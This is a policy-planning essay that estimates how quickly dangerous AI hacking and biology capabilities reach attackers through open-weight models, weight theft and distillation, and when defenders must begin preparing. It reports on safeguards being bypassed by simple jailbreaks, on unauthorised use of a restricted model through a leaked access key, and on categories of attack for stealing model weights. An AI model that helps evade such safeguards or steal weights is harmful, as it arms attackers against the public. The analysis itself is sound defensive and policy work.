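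Some users won't even need to remove a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the next version's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 helps with building cyberattacks and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do.

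People also keep improving models after their release, so a planner should add the allowance for better tools to an open model's test scores before estimating what attackers can do with it.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

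Epoch AI found a lag in hacking twice as long as Kimi's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because the measured lag depends on the date, the benchmark and the kind of ability.

The date matters because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days accumulated afterwards. Barry's figure predates those weights. The lag on release day is more useful for planning because that is when attackers gain something new. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

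A plan shouldn't depend on open models catching up with closed ones just because the lag has been shrinking. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated from a single benchmark, half in jest, and calculated that open models would catch up around 3 December 2026, though it warned that a single benchmark doesn't give a complete picture. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. A planner could make the same mistake with Mozilla's figures. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

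The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle a new problem. Zvi suspects that Kimi K3 also did better on benchmarks than it does in practice. His median guess is that it is six months behind, about twice Raschka's release-day figure for the same model.

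The evidence conflicts on whether open models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, which is shorter than the lag it finds in hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which was released in June. The model matched a closed model from six months earlier (December 2025) overall, but one from only four months earlier (February 2026) in hacking.

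Part of the explanation may be that open models keep up better on single skills than on whole operations. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each require one skill, but almost seven months behind on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

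AISI's range for hacking is thus four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. The firm Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

A reasonable central assumption is that open models lag the closed frontier by six months in hacking and four months in general ability. The hacking figure is near the middle of three separate estimates. The cautious values are four months for hacking, which is the bottom of AISI's range, and two months for general ability, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on its release day. If the next two leading open releases both come within four months of the closed frontier on long simulated attacks, the central value for hacking should become four months.

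When AI improves faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability. If the time horizon doubles every 4.8 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 42% as long as the frontier model can (1 divided by 2^(6/4.8)). If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is 31%. Zvi makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". Defenders still have six months to make repairs, but they have to prepare for a bigger change in what attackers can do.

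### What it takes to run an open model

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The setup Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips. Users with less equipment must use a weaker model. On one widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 below.

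Even a model that runs on a single chip may need one built for data centres. Tom's Hardware mentions a small model, Inkling-Small, that needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming card has.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, estimates that models that run on ordinary consumer hardware lag the frontier by a year or less. That estimate is old for this field. Small models have improved since then, but the frontier has also moved faster and the leading open models have become very large, so the lag could now be shorter or longer. Twelve months is a usable central value, with 18 months as the slow case.

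Most attackers don't need to own the hardware to run a model, because they can rent chips or pay a company that hosts open models. But both leave payment records, and the provider can close the account. Attackers who can run a model at home avoid this last control.

### Access lags for states, groups and individuals

An actor's access lag is the open-weight lag plus the time the actor needs to find computing power, learn to use the model and fit it into an attack. Some actors can skip the wait for open weights. The table gives planning values for the access lag in attacks that need only software. The lag is counted from the public release of the closed model, because outsiders usually can't tell when its developer first had the capability. If the developer warns the government before the release, the government has that much time on top of the values in the table.

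| Actor | How the actor gets the capability | Central lag | Cautious lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own AI companies | Unreleased domestic models, or accounts under false names | 3 months | None |
| Organised criminal or terrorist group | Open weights on rented chips | 9 months | 4 months |
| Individual with little skill | A small open model at home, or a hosted one | 12 months | 6 months |

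These values are judgements based on the measured lags. For a state such as China, three months assumes that its companies' private models are about three months ahead of the ones they release, which nobody outside those companies can check. The cautious value is zero because hostile states can sometimes use the closed models directly. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in late 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers had used Anthropic's own model. The consultancy, which sells cyber defence, adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous attack tools against several government organisations in another Asian country. A state without an AI industry is closer to the second row, though it can pay for more chips and better staff.

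For an organised group, the central value is the six-month lag for hacking plus three months to build and test its tools. The cautious value assumes that open models are four months behind and that the group already has its tools. An unskilled individual has to wait until a model can do nearly the whole job, or until someone packages it into an easy-to-use tool. The central value for an individual is twelve months, which matches Epoch's figure for consumer hardware. The cautious value assumes that the individual pays for a hosted model as soon as one is good enough.

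The table doesn't apply to a pathogen or a nerve agent. Open-weight models can give advice on these, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s, but its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody.

Better advice might have helped the cult avoid some of its mistakes, so its failure is only partly reassuring. A planner can use the open-weight lag to estimate when unfiltered advice will become available, then ask biosecurity specialists how much longer each kind of actor would need. A group may need years, while a state that already has a weapons laboratory may need hardly any extra time.

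### The objection from slow adoption

Lags of a few months can look implausibly short, because organisations often take much longer to adopt new technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest version of this objection. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and using those products, and argues that use can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them.

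AI appeared to be following the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect the slowest uptake where mistakes can be fatal, because regulators and managers there demand evidence first. If attackers were equally slow to adopt AI, a planner could add years to every row of the table.

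Economists use "diffusion" to mean uptake across an economy, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. That process is adoption. A hospital, for example, has adopted a model when its staff rely on it every day. To a security planner, a hacking capability has diffused to a gang once the gang can use it, even if no other gang does.

Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers helps show which obstacles apply to both. When developers named their main difficulties with open models, 27% chose the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 23% the complexity of running the models. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. A gang faces the same cost and complexity, but it can ignore compliance rules and tolerate failures that a hospital can't.

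Scott Alexander answered the objection for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that chatbots were spreading quickly even in careful professions, because doctors and lawyers could start using them without waiting for their institutions to approve. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, also depends on only one kind of early adopter, AI companies that use their models for research.

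This reply is incomplete for the economy as a whole, because the gains from electric power came from reorganisation, and a doctor who consults a chatbot hasn't reorganised her hospital. It applies much better to attackers, who need nobody's permission and can start using a tool the day it appears. Average uptake also matters less for a catastrophe than for economic growth, because productivity rises when thousands of firms change how they work, whereas a single capable group could carry out an attack even if everyone else ignored the technology.

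Attackers can still be slow to adopt AI, out of laziness rather than caution. Sanabria, a security specialist, writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that criminals avoid extra work unless forced to do it. In September 2026 he had seen little sign that they routinely used AI to find new software flaws, since years-old flaws still earned them enough. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job.

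Events since the release of GLM-5.3 in August give some support to both sides. More than a month after the release, Lambert, a researcher who defends open models, wrote that little seemed to have changed. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. For example, a hacker who can attack Firefox must still get people to visit his website. Nobody has shown that open models caused the October hacks.

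The objection is therefore still a reason to expect a delay between access and widespread attacks, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay before the first serious attack. Most gangs may need more than the three months assumed in the table to build tools, but the most capable gang matters more to a planner who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

Slow adoption also hurts defenders, who mostly work in the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If a water company takes three years to adopt AI tools for finding its security flaws, and a gang takes nine months to adopt tools for exploiting them, the company is exposed for more than two years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on attackers being slow, and they accept something close to the diffusion assumption on misuse. They doubt that anyone can keep capable models away from bad actors for long, and they want most defences placed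 outside the model, for example in the filters that check incoming email.

### Why the assumption is not a case for a ban

Open models have large benefits. A clinic or a bank can run one on its own machines, so patient records or customer data stay on site. AISI adds that no provider can alter or retire an open model that others depend on, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Amazon aims its open model, Ergo, at companies that want to stop sending their data to a model vendor, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* puts its price at one-tenth that of the closed models ahead of it.

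Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes users that commercial vendors would probably never serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

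Defenders against cyberattacks use open models too. @IT reports that Hugging Face, while under cyberattack, first asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used one of Z.ai's GLM models to defend itself. That model was useful because of its weak refusals, which worry SaferAI.

In July 2026 the White House suggested it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. Many of the signatories profit from open models, but they also had a practical argument. A ban on use would bind companies that obey the law while attackers kept the copies they already had, and a ban on American releases would not stop Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot from releasing their models.

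In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Organisations can prepare in this way whether or not governments restrict open models.

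Governments and developers can also lengthen the lag without a ban. Zelikow and colleagues want independent evaluation. If that evaluation delayed one dangerous release by three months, defenders with a six-month lag would have nine months for repairs instead of six.

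## Setting the assumption about theft

All the access lags above assume that the weights of closed models stay private. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief's lag falls to zero. It can even be negative, because AI companies usually run their best models internally before customers can use them, as Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos*, a May 2026 policy memo.

Zelikow and colleagues treated such thefts as possible in theory. A planner deciding whether to assume that one will happen needs to know what thieves can take and how well developers protect it.

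### What a thief can take

Model weights are the most valuable target for theft. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to smuggle out (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, April 2026). Whoever has them gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training.

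Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a company uses to design and train its models. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry secrets in their heads to their next employer. A criminal gang could do little with an algorithmic secret, but a state or company with its own chips could use it to get more out of every later training run. Stolen weights, by comparison, provide only one model, fixed at the date of the theft. Thieves may also want training data or chip designs, though Toner says a chip design is of limited use without access to the most advanced factories.

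Distillation means sending a model a large number of requests and training another model on the answers, which requires no break-in. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and academics do it for research. It becomes a form of theft when a competitor does it against the owner's terms. Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Distillation mostly supplies training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model.

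### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) based on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
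- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- indirect access to data or networks
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real organisations. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer. RAND's experts thought that eight of the vectors were probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for leading states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

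RAND then defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
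| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can each run over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

RAND words the top level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

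### Where developers stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 11 of the company policies it compares cover the security of model weights. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, but provide little evidence of whether their defences work.

Anthropic has published enough about its AI Safety Levels (ASL) to place the security it intends on RAND's scale. According to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, ASL-2 security defends against opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and ASL-3 security is meant for sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that it also narrowed the standard that month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, but the new version excluded all sophisticated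 insiders and all insiders working for a state.

ASL-3 is therefore close to SL3 against outside attackers but weaker against skilled insiders. Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even this standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that ASL-3 requires protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres Anthropic uses.

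In its August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic said its security still could not stop either sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown chains of software flaws, according to the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop them. Rosen and Covino are more pessimistic, and judge that most frontier companies are also vulnerable to highly capable criminals, which would put those companies below SL3.

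These are opinions, because auditors have had no agreed standard to check against. At a July 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST (2026), speakers were still presenting separate proposals for an SL3 standard, an SL5 standard and a government framework for AI data centres. Until an audit shows otherwise, a planner can assume that the best-protected developers are near SL3 and that none has reached SL4.

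Security against theft may improve. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers, but warns that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Why the top level takes years and needs government help

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It expected some of the work needed to reach SL5 to take years, and expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

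The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, has since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. A company following the standard would develop its models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network it would keep the weights in enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

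A company can't add all this quickly. It needs buildings that meet the rules for handling top-secret intelligence, including shielding against signals that leak from electronic equipment. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough of this shielding outside classified sites. The company also needs chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip designers take years to develop such features, so AI companies must ask for them while a chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips don't plan for physical attacks on the hardware.

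The main reason to involve government is to vet staff. A company can interview engineers and call their references, but it can't investigate them as a government does before granting a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues think that companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet staff well enough. Toner adds that state employment laws may discourage even the vetting and monitoring that companies could do themselves. Governments also know more about the attackers. Rosen and Covino want the National Security Agency to give AI developers the help with detecting threats that it already gives other industries. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's original study, proposes a national programme to reach the top security level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

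The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. SL5's main use would be to protect a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic finds it plausible that its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the strongest security will arrive at least a year after the models that most need it.

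### The public record

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Toner's testimony, which lists known thefts from AI companies, includes no such case.

The closest cases to theft are leaks. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online after the company shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model approaching GPT-4's performance had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

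Thefts of other secrets are better documented. An intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. The public learned of it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. In early April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

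People have also used a restricted model without permission. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. According to rud.is, the key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors obtained no weights, but someone planning a single attack may need only two weeks of access to a model.

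Distillation has happened on the largest scale. In early 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek again that September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. All these claims come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse.

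### How much distillation explains

Toner told the senators not to count on greatly lengthening the open-weight lag by stopping Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation. She thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors matter at least as much. Chinese researchers make real advances of their own, and spies and departing employees can supply methods that no model would reveal in its answers. She concludes that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress.

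Anthropic's tests of its own defences give some idea of what distillation can transfer. The company shortens and paraphrases some of the reasoning its models would otherwise show, because that text is especially useful for training. To test these defences, it trained other models on the altered transcripts and measured how much they improved, as rud.is describes. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, so models must have been learning those skills from unprotected transcripts. Results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust".

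Distillation therefore passes on some of the abilities that worry planners most, but nobody can say by how many months it shortens the lag. A planner should keep the six-month central value for hacking even if American companies announce much better defences against copying. Toner also warns against policies that target distillation alone, because they could block legitimate customers or divert staff from catching people who use the models for cyberattacks.

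### From a yearly chance to an assumption

Suppose that five companies have frontier models and that each has an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. Over three years there are 15 company-years, each with a 95% chance of passing without a theft. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. If each company's yearly chance is 1% instead, the chance of at least one theft is about 14%.

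Neither the 5% rate nor the 1% rate comes from data, and the public record can't settle which is closer to the truth. The chance of seeing no thefts in fifteen company-years would be 46% if the true rate were 5%, and 86% if it were 1%. A record with no thefts therefore favours the lower rate by less than two to one, even if every theft becomes public. Many thefts probably wouldn't become public, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never come to light.

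The risks at different companies aren't fully independent, because companies share cloud providers, chip makers and data suppliers, and one flaw could expose several of them in the same year. If each company's own annual risk stays at 5%, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft because thefts are concentrated in fewer years, but it makes those years much worse. In the extreme case, where a thief gets either all five models in a given year or none, the chance of at least one theft over three years falls from 54% to 14%.

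Thefts could also be spread out more evenly than chance would spread them. A state that wants one frontier model may attack the least protected company and, once it succeeds, leave the others alone. If no two thefts happened in the same year, the chance of a theft would be 25% per year and about 58% over three years. Links between companies can therefore put the three-year chance far below 54% but only slightly above it.

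A rising rate would matter more. If the yearly chance at each company went from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the three-year figure would be about 85%. Anthropic has given reasons to expect some increase. It is adding computing sites with uneven security, and attackers' skills are growing faster than its ability to stop them. Its safeguards may also raise the rate, because stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

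Even the lower figure of 14% is high enough to plan on, since it falls within Britain's estimate for a new pandemic, so a planner doesn't have to choose between 14% and 54%. A reasonable central assumption is that within three years a capable state will obtain the weights of at least one closed frontier model, and that the public won't know at the time. The theft would reduce that state's access lag to zero or less.

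The cautious assumption is that the stolen weights also end up online, as Llama's did. An organised group would then not have to wait six months for an open model with the same hacking ability, so its central lag would fall from nine months to the three months it needs to build its tools.

If independent auditors found that every frontier developer had reached SL4, planners could limit the central assumption to the few thefts that a leading state makes a top priority. If a criminal gang stole a frontier model's weights, planners should make the cautious assumption the central one.

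### What stolen weights are worth

Stolen weights quickly become outdated. At the central rate of innovation, a stolen model will handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the best new models can after one year. A country that wants to lead in AI would therefore gain little for the effort of a major espionage operation.

An attacker needs a model that can find flaws the target hasn't yet fixed. Even so, a stolen model ages, which limits how much difference the theft makes. Open models reach the same level of hacking ability about six months later, so a theft brings the danger forward by roughly that much. Defences that would have been ready in time for the open model may then come half a year too late. A theft would bring the danger forward by more if developers stopped releasing their best open models, because theft might then be the only way to get such abilities without safeguards.

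The thief may also be able to steal more than once. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders typically go undetected for years. A state with lasting access to a company's network could take each new model as it appears, so its copies would never be far out of date.

Running a stolen model also takes computing power, perhaps more than the largest open models need. A gang could rent chips, but it would then be running an easily recognised stolen model on someone else's machines. States have their own chips, and even a modest data centre would be enough for a hacking team, since RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens with a frontier model cost less than half a cent.

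The same data centre could not run the thousands of copies that a leading company can use to speed up its research. This need for computing power is a good reason to name a state as the thief in the central assumption, and to expect the theft to help it with particular operations more than with overtaking the victim.

### What strong security costs

Strict security slows research. RAND finds that the measures needed for SL4 sacrifice much more productivity and convenience than those for lower levels. Its experts argued most about the most burdensome measures. Some insisted that a company can't protect its weights unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others called such a limit unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed just as sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

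Meeting SL5 may require companies to give up some training methods entirely. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to use encrypted drives to carry any transfer between buildings above a set limit, and they admit that this could make such training infeasible. Companies would also find it hard to serve customers from an isolated network. RAND thinks that nobody can yet use products already on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

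Anthropic has begun to measure how much isolated networks would slow its work. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes an earlier security project to simulate its main work on such networks at very small scale. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase to September to work on general improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published how much productivity it lost.

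The loss matters because rivals may not accept the same burden. If strict security slowed a company's research by a tenth, the company would fall about five weeks further behind an equal rival each year. That is a lot when the best open model is only three months behind the closed ones. A company acting alone therefore has a strong reason to stop at SL3. Rules that bind every frontier developer would remove much of that reason.

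Companies can also reduce the cost of protecting model weights. Most employees who use a model never need to read its weights, so a company can give them a restricted interface instead of direct access. RAND's experts strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while the chip works on it, though it was not ready for general use in 2024. A company can also reserve the strictest measures for models that do its own research. These models are easier to isolate because they don't have to serve customers.

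### Whether assuming theft encourages it

People who expect a theft may put less effort into preventing one, and Anthropic's record gives this worry some support. Its original policy promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with commitments it believed it could meet on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change partly by citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's finding was meant to show how much work remained, but Anthropic also used it as a reason to promise less. The company argues that it is being honest about what one developer can do, and it still publishes what it thinks the whole industry should do.

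In the worked example, better security at each company could make a theft within three years about a quarter as likely, so giving up on security would be a mistake. Security also affects who is likely to steal the weights. A company at SL3 may still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, but it will probably keep them from a crime syndicate that would sell them to anyone.

Planners can avoid most of the problem by stating whom the assumption is for. When cities decide how many fire engines to buy, they assume that buildings will catch fire, but they still enforce fire codes. Similarly, a health ministry or power company should assume that somebody will steal a frontier model, because it cannot control the developer's security. The developer should have to show which attackers it can stop, and should not be allowed to cite the ministry's assumption as an excuse for weak security.

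## Working out when preparation has to start

The assumptions about innovation, diffusion and theft tell a planner roughly when attackers will have a dangerous capability. To get a start date, the planner also needs the lead time of the mitigation, which runs from the decision to start until the protection works. The calculation is:

latest start = date the capability first appears + shortest access lag − lead time

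The innovation assumption gives the date, and the diffusion and theft assumptions give the lag. Access lags start at a model's public release, so the date should be a release date. Lead time includes getting approval and money, buying or building, delivery, and training, since a stockpile of masks offers no protection until hospitals know how to order from it.

Suppose attackers get the capability from an open-weight model seven months after the capability first appears. The number is illustrative, though Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry about that far behind the American frontier. A company that needs three months to patch can start up to four months after the capability appears (7 − 3 = 4). A health ministry that needs 24 months to stockpile protective equipment must start at least 17 months before the capability appears (7 − 24 = −17).

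Suppose somebody steals the model and puts its weights online, which cuts the lag to two months. The company must start patching one month before the capability appears, and the ministry must start stockpiling 22 months before. Both start dates move five months earlier. The company can also no longer wait to see what the new model can do before it commits any money, which the ministry could never do.

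### Why the shortest route sets the date

If a capability can reach attackers by three routes that take two, seven and twelve months, the average lag is seven months. But a defence that is ready after seven months leaves everyone exposed for five months, because attackers can get the capability by the quickest route after two.

Planning around the smallest of several best-guess lags is still a little optimistic. Suppose a capability can spread by two independent routes, each equally likely to take four months or ten. Each route has an average lag of seven months, but there is a 75% chance that at least one takes four, so the expected shortest lag is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 months. With four such routes, it falls to about 4.4 months. The more ways a capability can spread, the more a planner should lean towards shorter, more cautious estimates of the lag.

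A route counts only if it leads to someone who would carry out the attack being planned for. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model may want to read a ministry's email but not to extort money from hospitals. A hospital preparing for ransomware can therefore use the lag for organised groups, which is nine months in the central case (six until open weights arrive and three to build tools) and four months in the cautious case. A power company that fears a hostile state should assume no lag, so its defences must work on the day the model appears.

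### Fast and slow innovation

The date when the capability arrives is the hardest term to estimate. This illustration uses a time horizon of 160 hours as a proxy for the dangerous capability and assumes the horizon grows from 27 hours in November 2026 at the three rates used earlier. The other columns of the table give the latest start dates for the three-month patching effort and the 24-month stockpile.

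| Doubling time | Capability appears | Patching, 7-month lag | Patching, 2-month lag | Stockpile, 7-month lag | Stockpile, 2-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (fast) | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 | Jul 2027 | Mar 2026 | Oct 2025 |
| 4.8 months (central) | Nov 2027 | Mar 2028 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2026 | Jan 2026 |
| 7 months (slow) | May 2028 | Sep 2028 | Apr 2028 | Dec 2026 | Jul 2026 |

By December 2026, five of the six stockpiling dates had passed, and the sixth fell that month. The patching dates were all at least seven months away.

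If preparation starts too late, it is still worth working out how long people will be exposed. A stockpile begun in December 2026 is complete in December 2028. With a seven-month lag, people are exposed for nine months at the fast rate, six at the central rate and none at the slow rate. With a two-month lag, they are exposed for 14, 11 and five months. Masks are useful as they arrive, so if deliveries are even, the ministry will already have three-quarters of its stockpile when the six-month gap begins. A vaccine factory protects nobody until it can make vaccine, so a late start does more harm there.

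If innovation stalls before 160 hours, the formula gives no date, and the ministry has to use the risk of ordinary pandemics to justify its masks.

Switching from the fast rate to the slow one moves each start date by nine months, and the theft moves it by five. Changing the lead time from three months to 24 moves it by 21 months. A planner with limited research time should probably spend it on lead times, which are also easier to study than the future of AI.

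### How long defences take

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that defences against biological attack can't be improvised the way software patches can. When Anthropic's Mythos model threatened to expose flaws in important software, companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and repair them, and may have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stocks of equipment take much longer, so the United States has to start on them before models make biological weapons easier to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to set up pathogen surveillance, screening of DNA orders and stockpiles in advance, but they don't estimate how long any of this takes.

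Software patches and masks differ mostly because masks are physical goods. Once a programmer has written a patch, copies cost nothing and a vendor can send them to millions of machines overnight, but somebody has to manufacture each mask, ship it, store it and replace it when it expires.

For software, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Three months is therefore a fair allowance for dealing with one flaw in software that has enough maintainers.

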